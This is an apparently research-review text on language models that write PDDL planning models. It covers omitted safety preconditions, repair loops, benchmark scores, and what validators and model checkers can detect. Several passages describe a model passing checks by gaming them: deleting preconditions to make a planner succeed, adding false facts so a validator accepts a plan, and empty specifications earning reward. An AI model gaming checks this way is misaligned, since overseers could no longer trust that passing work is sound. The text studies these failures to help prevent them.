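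Actions written separately can also use different names for the same predicate. Liu and colleagues give the example of tile-clear and tile-free. Suppose put-down-pan requires and deletes clear(trivet), while put-down-cup requires and deletes free(trivet), and the initial state lists both facts. After the robot sets a hot pan on the trivet, clear(trivet) is false but free(trivet) is still true, so the planner can have the robot put a cup on top of the pan. Each action looks correct when read alone. Liu and colleagues use a language model to look for such duplicates after each action is written, and send any it finds back for correction.

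### Syntax errors and revisions

A syntax checker finds undeclared predicates, wrong types and missing arguments, but it doesn't detect missing preconditions, because an action with too few preconditions is still valid syntax. Correcting a syntax error can also introduce an omission. If put-down-pan requires heatproof(?s) but the domain file never declares that predicate, the language model can either add the declaration or delete the precondition, and the checker will accept either fix.

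A similar choice arises when a planner does not support part of PDDL. In the briefcase and paycheck example, a modeller would naturally state that every object in the briefcase moves with it. PDDL expresses this with the keyword "forall" and a *conditional effect*, an effect that occurs only in some states. Liu and colleagues' system reports "forall" as an unsupported feature. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a repair agent that runs when earlier revisions have failed. Its prompt forbids conditional effects and numerical quantities so that a simple planner can read the file.

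The same prompt tells the agent to encode all constraints explicitly, and a careful modeller could do so by writing separate actions for an empty and a loaded briefcase. Deleting the clause is less work and would also let the planner run, but the model would no longer track the paycheck. A side effect could disappear this way, though these sources do not report observing it.

### What makes a system accept a model

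After the syntax check, most current systems run a planner. They differ in what else they require before they stop revising.

Liu and colleagues use the least demanding stopping rule, which requires only that a planner find a plan for one sample problem. If two planners both fail, two language-model agents each interpret one planner's output and debate what to change, and a third agent combines their suggestions, for up to three rounds. Using the final models, planners found plans for 95 percent of the test problems in ten domains when the system ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash, and 93 percent when it ran on GPT-5-mini. These results rely on the same kind of signal as the stopping rule, namely whether a planner finds a plan. In the Movie domain, the planner found a plan for every problem although the model lacked 15 percent of the reference effects.

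Other systems use the planner for more demanding checks. In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (2024), a domain counts as valid for a problem if the plan uses every generated action. *UniDomain* (2025) builds models from recorded robot demonstrations and has a language model write five test problems. By default, a planner must solve at least three of them. A language model then checks the action sequence for steps that violate physical or operational common sense.

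*Planning in the Dark* replaces the expert with a choice among many candidates. Several copies of a language model, set to give varied answers, each write a schema for every action. The schemas from ten copies could be combined, one per action, into 31,483 models. A sentence encoder, which converts text into vectors that are closer together when the meanings are similar, scores how well each schema matches its description. Discarding poor matches left 1,051 models and raised the share that a planner could use from 10.9 to 23.0 percent. The system ranks the resulting plans by the total similarity score of the schemas behind them. Four human assessors ranked its plans third out of five on average, behind plans from a reference model and ahead of plans that a language model wrote directly.

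Huang and colleagues trained the encoder partly on schemas from which they had removed a precondition or effect, so it has some ability to detect omissions. But it compares the schema only with the description. In their library domain, some generated models let the robot stack books only if they belonged to the same category, while others had no such rule. The right model depends on what the user wants. If the user wants sorted shelves but never says so, the encoder has no basis for selecting the stricter model.

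*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model feedback based on a reference model without showing it that model. One kind of feedback comes from plans known to work. A validator runs them in the generated model and reports any unmet precondition or goal. The other kind comes from *landmarks*, here sets of actions, at least one of which must appear in every plan for a problem. If plans from the generated model contain none of the actions in a landmark, the language model receives a message. The system tries several messages at each stage, keeps the resulting models in a search tree, and expands the most promising. It stops when all the known plans run.

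As proved earlier, a model whose only fault is missing preconditions or delete effects always passes that test. Landmark feedback can detect such omissions. Suppose the kitchen has a cold pan on the trivet and a hot one on the stove, and the reference model forbids putting hot pans on the counter. Every plan for clearing the stove must then include lifting the cold pan off the trivet. If the generated model lacks that precondition, its shortest plan skips this step. Landmark feedback can report the missing step, but not if another plan in the planner's list includes it.

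Oswald and colleagues score each generated model by averaging the share of reference plans that run in it and the share of the generated model's plans that run in the reference model. An overly restrictive model lowers the first share, and an overly permissive one lowers the second. With GPT-5-mini, the average score over eight domains rose from 54 percent without feedback to about 72 percent with landmark feedback and search. Combining both kinds of feedback with search produced a perfect score at least once in 20 trials for every domain, though only once for the hardest.

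Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, use a planner both to prepare training data and to check the output. Their system writes only the problem file, for an existing domain file. They train a language model on correct examples, then on pairs of correct and damaged files to teach it to prefer the correct ones. When the trained model produces a file that fails, the system feeds back the planner's diagnosis until the file is executable or five iterations have passed. For Llama 3.1-8B, the share of readable files that a planner could solve rose from 9.7 to 80.7 percent. Training produced nearly all of this gain, and the repair loop added only 0.6 points.

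Jiang and colleagues keep a damaged file as a bad example only if it is unsolvable or leads to a much worse plan than the original. A file that omits one of the user's goals will usually meet neither condition, because dropping a goal makes the task easier. Their method therefore probably does little to train the language model to reject that kind of omission, although the correct examples still show it what a complete file looks like.

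*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets a language-model agent decide when to check syntax, run the planner, edit the files and stop. A second language model acts as a critic, reading the description and the plan but never the PDDL. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system produced plans that worked in a simulated environment for 95 of 106 problems. Without the critic, that number fell to 73, and the number of plans that failed in the environment rose from 9 to 28.

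In one recorded run, the task was to move coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. The description didn't say that a ring underneath another is out of reach, and the agent's model left this out too, with no predicate for the order of rings on a peg. The planner found an 11-action plan in which the robot puts the yellow ring on top of the green one and then picks up the green one. After the critic flagged this plan, the agent added the predicate peg_empty and required an empty peg for every placement. The planner then found a 15-action plan that works.

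The new rule forbids moves that are possible in the real world, as Laule and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that other fixes were possible. For example, if five pegs each hold one ring and every ring is on the wrong peg, a robot that can stack rings can sort them. Under the revised model, the robot can lift a ring but can only put it back on the same peg, because all the others are occupied, so the planner finds no solution. The revision replaced an omission that made the model too permissive with a restriction that happened not to matter for the original problem.

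### Whether solvability feedback favours permissive models

The earlier proof implies that a loop that revises a model only when the planner fails will usually leave permissive omissions in place. The loops described above test whether the planner succeeds on tasks that are meant to be solvable. A tester could catch permissive omissions by adding tasks that should have no solution, such as clearing the stove when the only other surface is a wooden table. If the planner finds a plan for one of these tasks, the model is missing something.

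Such loops may also create permissive omissions. Suppose the generated kitchen model requires a heatproof surface for the pan, but the problem file doesn't list heatproof(trivet). The planner reports that the goal is unreachable. Adding the missing fact would solve the problem, but so would deleting the precondition from put-down-pan, and the planner's report doesn't show which edit is right. PDDLCoder's reports also include actions that the planner discarded because their preconditions were impossible, which might point the language model to the precondition. Deleting it would remove the counter's protection in every later task that uses the domain file.

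In the extreme case, a model with no preconditions and no delete effects can solve any task with positive goals if each goal fact is true at the start or added by some action. Such a model would get a perfect score for solvability but would be useless for planning tasks in a real kitchen.

When a system selects among finished candidates, part of this bias follows from the proof. If two models from a pool like the one in *Planning in the Dark* are identical except that one lacks a positive precondition, a filter that keeps only solvable models may discard the stricter model and keep the weaker one. It can do the opposite only if the search runs out of resources. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and similarity scores may favour the stricter model when the description mentions the condition.

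The claim is an inference when applied to revision by a language model. The language model can also draw on the description, and its instructions may tell it to preserve the meaning. Jiang and colleagues ask for minimal edits that preserve the meaning, and Liu and colleagues' feedback on unreachable goals suggests adding missing predicates or effects. Their final models contained 98 to 99 percent of the reference preconditions, which makes widespread deletion unlikely. However, their loop stops at the first plan, so there may have been few revisions.

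The PDDLCoder experiments give some indirect support. When the agent could only create, read and edit files, 19 of 106 runs ended without a plan, 19 with a plan that failed in the environment, and 68 with one that worked. When it also had the syntax and planning tools, but not the critic, 5 runs ended without a plan, 28 with a failing plan, and 73 with a working one, so failing plans increased more than working ones. Laule and colleagues ran each version once and didn't report which edits led to the failures, so deleted preconditions are only one possible explanation.

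*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on revision. Its loop writes problem files and accepts a file only if it has a valid plan, a language-model critic approves it, and it passes other checks. On 60 problems from three domains, repair raised the share of accepted files from 40.0 to 41.7 percent but lowered the share that exactly matched the reference from 66.7 to 56.7 percent. When the prompt included a worked example, repair left acceptance at 48.3 percent and lowered exact matches from 71.7 to 65.0 percent.

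Revision can therefore move a file away from the reference without making it much more acceptable. This isn't evidence that revision removes preconditions, because the domain file was fixed and a file can differ from the reference and still be faithful. The critic may be partly responsible. In a manual check of 24 outputs, it agreed with human judgement on only 13 and rejected eight files that people considered faithful.

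Changing the prompt can also raise solvability while lowering correctness. In the drone experiments, asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step about objects, preconditions and effects raised the share of solved problems by about 16 percent. But slightly fewer of the resulting plans ran in the reference models, and slightly fewer reference plans ran in the generated models. Extra permissiveness in the generated models cannot fully explain this, because it would not make more reference plans fail.

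Training on such a signal may be riskier than a few rounds of revision, because training can reinforce a shortcut over many examples. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a related problem in software verification, where a language model writes a specification of what a program should do and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. An empty specification is easy to verify, so it can earn a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails. SpecRL gives empty specifications a reward of zero so that the model doesn't learn to prefer them. The equivalent in planning is an action with no preconditions, but a single missing precondition is much harder to penalise because the rest of the action looks normal.

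The claim would be fairly simple to test directly in domains that have a reference model. Researchers could save the generated model before and after each revision, count how many correct preconditions and delete effects the revision removed, and compare the counts for revisions prompted by planner failures with those for revisions prompted by other feedback.

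## How often generated models omit preconditions and effects

Researchers usually count the omissions in a generated planning model by comparing it with a reference model that a person wrote, which they treat as correct. Without a reference, they can check little more than whether the generated model works with a planner. The measures differ in what they detect, and a model with a dangerous omission can score well on most of them.

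### What the measures detect

The simplest measure is *executability*, the share of generated files that a PDDL parser accepts. A file can pass even if none of its actions has any preconditions. Some studies also compare the text of each generated file with a reference file by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. This comparison is not very informative. In *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the files that Llama 3.1 70B wrote were 84 percent similar to the reference files on average, but none were executable.

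*Component F1* compares the contents of each action. Let G be the set of preconditions that an action has in the generated model, and R the set it has in the reference model. Precision is the share of generated preconditions that belong there, and recall is the share of reference preconditions that the generated model contains:

precision = |G ∩ R| / |G|

recall = |G ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

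The score for a model is the average over its actions. Researchers calculate it separately for preconditions, effects and parameters.

If a language model reproduces the reference kitchen model perfectly except that put-down-pan lacks heatproof(?s), that action has two of its three preconditions, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8. The other two actions score 1, so the average F1 is 0.93. In general, if one of n preconditions is missing from one of N actions, the average falls by 1/(N(2n − 1)). For a model with 20 actions, the most that Hu and colleagues allow, and ten preconditions in the faulty action, the average falls by less than 0.003.

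Suppose the language model keeps all three preconditions and adds two more: the hand must not be free, and the pan must not already be on the surface. Both are always true while the robot is holding the pan, so the planner accepts the same plans as before. But precision falls to 3/5 and F1 to 0.75, lower than the F1 of the version whose plans burn the counter.

| Version of put-down-pan | Runs | Solves the original task | Precondition F1, this action | Precondition F1, whole model | Accepts the same plans as the reference |
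|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Heatproof condition missing | Yes | Yes | 0.80 | 0.93 | No |
| Two redundant conditions added | Yes | Yes | 0.75 | 0.92 | Yes |

In 2024 Oswald and colleagues proposed a test called *heuristic domain equivalence*, which compares how models behave instead of what they contain. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues define two models as equivalent under this test if every plan sampled from either model is valid in the other. The test ignores redundant conditions and detects a missing condition when a plan from the generated model fails in the reference model.

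The result depends on how many plans the researchers exchange. On the original kitchen task, the three shortest plans are the same with or without the heatproof condition. The next shortest have five actions, and without the condition, some of them put the hot pan on the counter before moving it to the trivet. A test would probably miss the missing condition if it took only one plan from each model, but would find it with a hundred. No number of plans would reveal that put-down-pan omits the effect scorched(counter), because no condition or goal mentions it.

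As shown earlier, solving tasks is no evidence that a model includes all the necessary preconditions and goals, so *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) adds a stricter check for evaluation. The generated model's goal, objects, object types, and action preconditions and effects must match those of the reference model, and the plan must also work when replayed in the reference model.

### Scores on Text2World

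Hu and colleagues built the Text2World benchmark from 1,801 PDDL files in public repositories and planning competitions. Discarding duplicates, very large files and poor-quality ones left 103 domains, each with an English description. Two serve as worked examples and 101 as tests. The descriptions list the predicates and actions but leave out the preconditions and effects, which the language model has to infer. Laule and colleagues point out that supplying the predicates is a limitation. It means the benchmark cannot test whether a language model would think of a predicate like heatproof by itself.

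In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of 16 language models when prompted without worked examples, with an F1 of 57.6 out of 100 for preconditions and 58.8 for effects. After up to three rounds of syntax correction, its scores rose to 65.0 and 67.3, and the share of its files that ran rose from 72 to 89 percent. With two worked examples in the prompt and the same corrections, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.3 for preconditions.

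These averages appear to count a file that doesn't run as zero, so they reflect both syntax and content. Dividing DeepSeek-R1's precondition score by the share of files that ran gives about 80 before correction and 73 after it. If the files that ran at the first attempt were unchanged, the ones that needed correction averaged only about 44 for preconditions, although their predicates scored about 89. These may have been the harder domains, but the correction prompt also leaves out the description, which makes a language model more likely to fix an error by deleting a condition that matters.

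There is some evidence that generated models omit preconditions and effects. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu checked the syntax after each action as well as at the end, and they report that the extra checks often produced incomplete or oversimplified actions. With GPT-4.1, the final precondition score fell from 62.9 to 58.4 under one generation procedure and from 64.5 to 59.6 under another.

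Their main experiment tested nine language models from 2025 on the same benchmark, with two worked examples in every prompt. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest precondition score after correction, 70.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.1. Both scores were above the 65.0 from February 2025 but below the 71.3 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached with two examples. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different parsers. In one of the procedures, 99 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's files ran, but its precondition score was only 69.4. Syntax was therefore almost no longer a problem, and the remaining problem was disagreement about content. Models released since then may do better.

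Preconditions scored 4 to 6 points below effects on average. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to state what an action does and leave its conditions implicit. For example, "Put the pan on the trivet" includes the effect but leaves out the precondition that the trivet is clear.

Hu and colleagues also read through the 101 models that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with worked examples in its prompt. They judged 24 correct, found syntax errors in 12, and found errors of content in the other 65. They counted 91 content errors:

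| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect preconditions | 27 |
| Missing or incorrect effects | 26 |
| Superfluous preconditions or effects | 16 |
| Missing or incorrect predicates or actions, against the description | 13 |
| Different wording with the same meaning | 9 |

Hu and colleagues group the first two rows as incomplete modelling, which was more than three times as common as superfluous content. This category includes preconditions and effects that were present but wrong, as well as those that were omitted.

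Spelling out the conditions in the description helped. The comparison is cleanest for GPT-4o, because 75 percent of its files ran after correction with either kind of description. Its precondition score rose from 56.4 to 65.1, or from about 75 to 87 counting only the files that ran. Among those files, stating every condition removed roughly half of the shortfall, even though the language model then had only to translate the conditions.

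### Domains that language models have not seen

Many studies use domains from old planning competitions, which language models have probably seen in training. Tantakoun and colleagues observe that chatbots often reproduce well-known domains such as Blocksworld in full without being asked to. They therefore wrote 24 new domains for ALPSBench, including a laundromat, a firefighting mission and a water supply. They gave nine language models the types and predicates, along with some information about each action.

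Given a one-line summary of each action, GPT-5-mini produced 24 files that all ran after correction, and its precondition score was about 66. The score was almost the same when the model was given only the actions' names and parameters. The language models were evidently filling in most conditions from general knowledge, which works for an action called light-fire but would not reveal that a fire blanket hangs behind a particular trivet.

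For the 16 easier domains, Tantakoun and colleagues tested heuristic equivalence with up to 100 plans for each of two problems. GPT-5-mini again had the best result, with 5 equivalent models out of 16. A model that runs and scores 66 for preconditions therefore usually accepts different plans from the reference model.

The planner that generates 100 plans couldn't handle the PDDL features in the eight hardest domains, so the researchers took one plan from each model for each of four problems there. They classified a generated model as *over-permissive* on a problem if the reference plan worked in it but its own plan failed in the reference model. They classified it as *over-restrictive* if its own plan worked in the reference model but the reference plan failed in the generated one.

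Over-permissive planning models were the most common discrepancy across the nine language models. The highest rate of agreement, from GPT-OSS-120B, was 34 percent of the problems. These results are the closest thing to a direct count of permissive omissions. Tantakoun and colleagues attribute the pattern to missing preconditions, which is plausible, although missing delete effects would produce it too. Because the test used only one plan from each planning model, it must also have passed some over-permissive models whose first plan happened to be harmless.

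### Language models as error detectors

People cannot read every generated file, so a second language model that could spot what is missing would be useful. Hu and colleagues tested this early on. Human annotators and a language model independently judged planning models that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and the prompt gave a missing precondition as an example of an error. The language model's verdicts were correct 55 percent of the time. Its recall was 45 percent, so it missed more than half of the faulty planning models. Its agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

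ALPSBench includes an easier version of this test with newer language models. The researchers took single actions from eight domains and added, deleted or reversed one item in some of the actions. When asked whether each action had an error, the nine language models together flagged 88 percent of the faulty actions. They also flagged 29 percent of the sound ones, so a modeller who relied on them would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

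Missing items were the hardest errors to find. The language models correctly answered 70.5 percent of the yes-or-no questions about missing items, compared with 83.0 percent for added ones. They identified the exact missing item only 44.5 percent of the time. When the question didn't specify the kind of error, the best language model, o4-mini, identified the faulty item or correctly reported no error in 75 percent of cases.

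Each of these questions concerns one planted change in an action that otherwise matches a finished model. A real generated file might have several faults, or lack the predicate needed to state the condition. Reviewers can also make a file worse. In experiments by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, suggestions from Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the precondition score of another model's files from 65.9 to 55.2, often by removing necessary conditions.

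### Problem files that run but differ from the task

Omissions also occur in problem files, the only files Rosa and colleagues ask a language model to write. One of their datasets, Planetarium, comes with a program that tests whether two problem files are equivalent in certain domains. With GPT-4.1-mini and no worked example, half of 60 files passed all of their system's checks, but only 27 percent were equivalent to the reference.

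Stronger language models nearly close this gap. All 60 files from Claude Opus 4.7 passed the same checks and were equivalent to the reference. Allowing for renamed objects, 46 matched it exactly, and the other 14 were different but equally good ways of writing the same problem.

This makes the results for PDDL 2.1, an extension with numbers and durations, hard to interpret. Of the 60 files GPT-5.5 wrote, 59 passed all the operational checks and 4 matched the reference. For Opus 4.7, 56 passed and 15 matched. No equivalence program exists for these domains, so nobody knows how many of the unmatched files are faulty. Rosa and colleagues do report recurring faults in their PDDL 2.1 experiments, including missing initial values and missing *metrics*, which specify a quantity for the planner to minimise or maximise. If a kitchen problem should minimise the time the burner stays on, a file without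 the metric still produces a valid plan, but that plan may leave the burner on longer than necessary.

### Models of open-ended situations

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) covers less tidy tasks than PDDL benchmarks, where the actions are known. The study, from the group PRISM AI Safety Research, has 44 scenarios: 10 toy environments for testing the evaluation itself, 9 simple games, 11 situations with conflicting interests or scarce resources, and 14 in which local norms matter. In one of these last 14, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them.

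Five language models turned these descriptions into *partially observable stochastic games*. Each game lists the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each outcome, and what each player can observe. It serves the same purpose as a PDDL file, but it can represent chance and several decision-makers. The results cover 410 first attempts.

In the games, 134 of 135 models passed a strict check for whether they would run and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 for structure was 0.366 and the median was 0.178. Djaffal and colleagues calculate F1 by aligning the names of players, states and actions, then comparing what can happen in the first three moves. They use *coverage* to mean the share of the reference structure that a generated model reproduces, which corresponds to recall.

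| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Games: exact matches out of 27 | Open-ended situations: coverage | Open-ended situations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

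In the games, coverage was higher than precision for all five, and Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the language models mostly added structure. In one bidding game, for example, Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts that the instructions explicitly ruled out, and produced a model with 101 states. But coverage never exceeded 0.56, so by this measure the generated models also lacked much of what the reference contained. A cruder comparison of the same files, which counts matching features, gives coverage of 0.78 to 0.94, so the estimate of how much was missing depends heavily on the matching method.

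The open-ended situations produced the opposite pattern. All of the five language models except Claude Opus 5 had high precision and low coverage, meaning that most of what they wrote was expected but they left out much of what should have been there. GPT-5.6 Sol's planning models were all mechanically valid, and 25 of 27 passed an automated checklist of required content, yet they covered only about a fifth of the expected structure. A planner has nothing to decide unless some player can choose between actions. In a separate count, only 1 of 11 valid planning models from GPT-5.6 Sol gave any player such a choice, compared with 11 of 11 from Claude Opus 5.

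Results also varied between attempts. For each of the 45 combinations of language model and game, the researchers sent the same prompt three times at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Only four combinations matched the reference all three times. A team that checks a generated planning model and then regenerates it for the next task cannot assume the check still applies.

Naming the country in the prompt also changed the models. For Qwen 3.8, it lowered structural F1 by 0.144 but the automated content score by only 0.019. In a scenario about an anonymous complaint against a manager, Llama's model for India let the robot move from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. With the label "USA (Native American)", the same complaint led to a chain of 16 states. If the intervening steps represent an inquiry the organisation requires, the shorter model has a permissive omission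 that depends on the label. Djaffal and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because nobody has yet judged which differences the scenarios justify.

The study's main limitation is the lack of human judgement. The researchers wrote a protocol for annotators to mark what each model must include, may include and must not include, but they have not run it. The structural scores also penalise legitimate differences in detail, such as splitting one state into two. Three of the ten hand-written toy models scored between 0.68 and 0.78, although all ten should have scored close to 1. Djaffal and colleagues attribute this to finer branching in the test models, but by their definitions extra branches should lower precision, and these models mainly had low coverage. A low coverage score may therefore partly reflect how the comparison works.

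The language models wrote the games with their reasoning turned off, which may have lowered their scores. The study also didn't run a planner on these games, so it doesn't show how often the differences would change what an agent does.

### What the scores imply about unsafe omissions

None of these studies measures unsafe omissions, and F1 doesn't determine how many preconditions or effects are missing. For a given F1, recall can lie anywhere between F1/(2 − F1) and 1. A precondition F1 of 70, about the best on Text2World, could come from models that contain every reference precondition plus many superfluous ones, or from models that lack 46 percent of the reference preconditions.

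Recall is the more useful measure of omissions, but few studies report it. Liu and colleagues are an exception, and they found recall of 98 to 99 percent. Their test set includes old competition domains such as Movie, so familiarity may explain part of the difference from ALPSBench. Even at 99 percent recall, a household model that needs 200 preconditions would lack two of them, possibly including the one that requires a heatproof surface.

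A reference model can have the same gap as the generated one. If the author of the reference kitchen never thought about heat, a generated model without heatproof(?s) gets a perfect score. A generated model that includes the condition gets 0.8 for put-down-pan, because the extra condition counts as superfluous. It would get the same score for omitting the condition if the reference included it. In a plan exchange, the safer model would count as over-restrictive. Some of the "added structure" in these studies may be sensible conditions that the reference lacks, although the invented bids clearly are not.

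It is also unclear whether generated models omit safety conditions more or less often than other conditions. People rarely write safety conditions down, and the experiments with fuller descriptions suggest that language models miss unstated conditions more often. But the training text of language models covers many common dangers, such as hot pans, so they may include heat resistance more reliably than an arbitrary rule about which crate fits on which truck. General knowledge doesn't help in the same way with unusual dangers, such as the blocked fire blanket.

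Researchers could settle this with fairly small changes to the existing benchmarks. Before generating any models, they could mark which preconditions and effects in the reference model protect against harm, then report recall for those separately. They could also add tasks in which ignoring a marked condition makes the plan shorter, like the one with the cold pan on the trivet, and count how often the planner takes the harmful shortcut.

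## What plan validators and model checkers can detect

Several kinds of program can check a planning model, or a plan made from it, before anyone carries out the plan. The weakest read only the model's text, and the strongest search every state the model can produce. They all work from written files, so they can find an omission only if it conflicts with something else in those files.

### Static checks

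Parsers and type checkers catch malformed text but not missing preconditions. A *consistency check* goes further by comparing different parts of a model with each other. In 2024, *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* described a system that ran such checks on models GPT-4 had written in JSON. Before a program converted each domain and problem to PDDL, the system looked for 15 kinds of error and sent each one it found back to GPT-4 with a suggested fix. About 90 percent of the errors involved types or parameters. Two rarer kinds were initial facts that no action requires (1.5 percent) and goal facts that no action adds (0.2 percent).

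The check for unused initial facts can reveal a missing precondition. If put-down-pan lacks heatproof(?s) but the initial state still lists the stove and the trivet as heatproof, no action requires those two facts, so the check reports them. It also reports hot(pan), which no action requires even in the correct kitchen model, so a modeller has to decide which report matters. The system suggested three fixes for an unused fact: delete it from the initial state, add it to some action's preconditions, or create an action that needs it. If the language model deletes the heatproof facts, it removes the last sign that a condition is missing.

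A *reachability check* tests which facts could ever be true and which actions could ever apply. It starts with the initial facts, adds every fact that applicable actions could add, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the initial state omits heatproof(trivet), no action can add it, so the robot can never put the pan on the trivet. The check can report both the unusable action and the missing fact. But dropping positive preconditions or delete effects never makes a fact unreachable in this check, so it mainly finds omissions that make the model too restrictive.

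The researchers ran their system five times on each of five domains. The goal was reachable in every run on the three simplest domains, in four runs on a household domain, and in one run on Tyreworld, the wheel-changing exercise. GPT-4's first Tyreworld models had 119 errors on average. The researchers said the checks could reduce the corrections left for a person but couldn't guarantee a correct model.

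### Replaying a plan

A plan validator takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan, and replays the plan one action at a time. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator first built for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans.

For the kitchen plan, the replay goes as follows:

| Step | Facts the validator looks for | Found? | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
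| turn-off-burner | burner-on | Yes | Removes burner-on, adds burner-off |
| pick-up-pan, from the stove | on(pan, stove), hand-free | Yes | Removes both, adds holding(pan) and clear(stove) |
| put-down-pan, on the trivet | holding(pan), clear(trivet), heatproof(trivet) | Yes | Removes holding(pan) and clear(trivet), adds on(pan, trivet) and hand-free |
| Goal | on(pan, trivet), burner-off | Yes | None |

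If the last action puts the pan on the counter instead, the validator rejects the plan. VAL can also give advice, which here would be to make heatproof(counter) true. Howey and colleagues designed this advice for people planning space operations, who would use it to correct the plan. A language model given the same advice could instead add heatproof(counter) to the problem file, and the plan would then pass even though the real counter would still burn.

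VAL can also check actions that take time and quantities that change continuously. In work on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander, VAL checked whether the battery stayed above a minimum charge while the solar panels charged it and other activities drained it. The charge could be above the minimum at the start and end of an activity but fall below it in between, so checking only those two points is not enough. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but −1 at t = 1. To check conditions like this, a validator has to find where the expression crosses zero.

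With a similar model of how the oil heats up, a validator could reject the plan that empties the dishwasher while the burner is on. The modeller would also have to require the oil to stay below its ignition temperature.

### Proving that the validator is correct

Validators can also have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL sometimes treated different facts as the same, such as P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB), because it ran the names in each fact together. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried.

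Their solution was to write a validator in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and to prove this theorem about it:

the validator accepts plan π for problem P ⟺ P is well formed and π is valid for P

One formally verified plan validator defines a valid plan in 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL, so a person can read the definition and judge whether it is correct. The validator runs about as fast as VAL. Its proof doesn't cover the parser that reads the files or the code that displays the result. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) reports that a verified validator now also exists for plans whose actions take time and can overlap.

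The correctness theorem for Abdulaziz and Lammich's verified validator relates a plan to a problem file, whether or not the file is accurate. Their definition of a state includes the closed-world assumption, so any fact the file doesn't list as initially true is treated as false. If a robot may wipe the stove only when burner-on is false, and the file omits burner-on even though the burner is on, the theorem guarantees that the validator will accept a plan to wipe the stove while it is lit.

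### From a valid plan to a safe one

People sometimes argue that a plan is safe because it passed a validator. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The validator accepted the plan for this domain file and this problem file.
2. The validator accepts only plans that are valid according to those files.
3. The files are faithful: the initial facts and the actions match the real situation, and the model's states show any change that bears on safety.
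4. The goal and constraints in the files rule out every plan that breaks the safety condition in the model's states.

It follows that carrying out the plan will not break the safety condition.

Running the validator establishes the first premise, and a proof like Abdulaziz and Lammich's supports the second. The fourth depends on whether somebody has written down the safety condition correctly. Validators that support constraints can check a plan against the written version.

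No plan validator tests whether the domain and problem files describe the world accurately. For example, the same files could describe two kitchens that differ only in their counters, one made of granite and the other of laminate, which scorches. If the files don't require a surface to be heatproof, a plan to put a hot pan on the counter is harmless in the first kitchen but damages the counter in the second. Even a validator that has been proven correct must give the same verdict for both kitchens, because its verdict depends only on the files and the plan.

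The name "validator" may add to the confusion. In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) use *validation* to mean checking that a model represents what the experts know and want, and *verification* to mean checking that a system meets its stated requirements. By these definitions, a plan validator performs verification. Cesta and colleagues also warn that errors in a planning model can lead to plans that are correct for the model but "of no use in the real world".

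Running a validator is still worthwhile, especially when a language model writes the plan directly. If a sound planner produced the plan from the same files, the validator repeats a check that the search already made, so it mainly protects against bugs in the planner.

### Searching every reachable state

A validator checks one plan, whereas a *model checker* searches all the states that any sequence of actions could reach. The user first states a property that should hold. A *safety property* says that something bad never happens. For the kitchen, one could require that no hot pan ever stands on a surface that isn't heatproof. In temporal logic, where G means "in every state", this is:

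G ¬(hot(p) ∧ on(p, s) ∧ ¬heatproof(s)), for every pan p and surface s

Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes the basic method of model checking. The program starts from the initial state, applies every possible action, and repeats this for each new state, recording the states it has visited. If it finds a state that violates the property being checked, it returns the sequence of actions that led there, known as a *counterexample*.

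The original kitchen has six reachable states. The pan can be on the stove, on the trivet or in the robot's hand, and the burner can be on or off. None of these states breaks the property. Now remove heatproof(?s) from the preconditions of put-down-pan, but keep the predicate and the initial facts that use it. The pan can now also stand on the counter, which makes eight reachable states. A search that tries shorter sequences first finds a counterexample of two actions:

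1. pick-up-pan, from the stove
2. put-down-pan, on the counter

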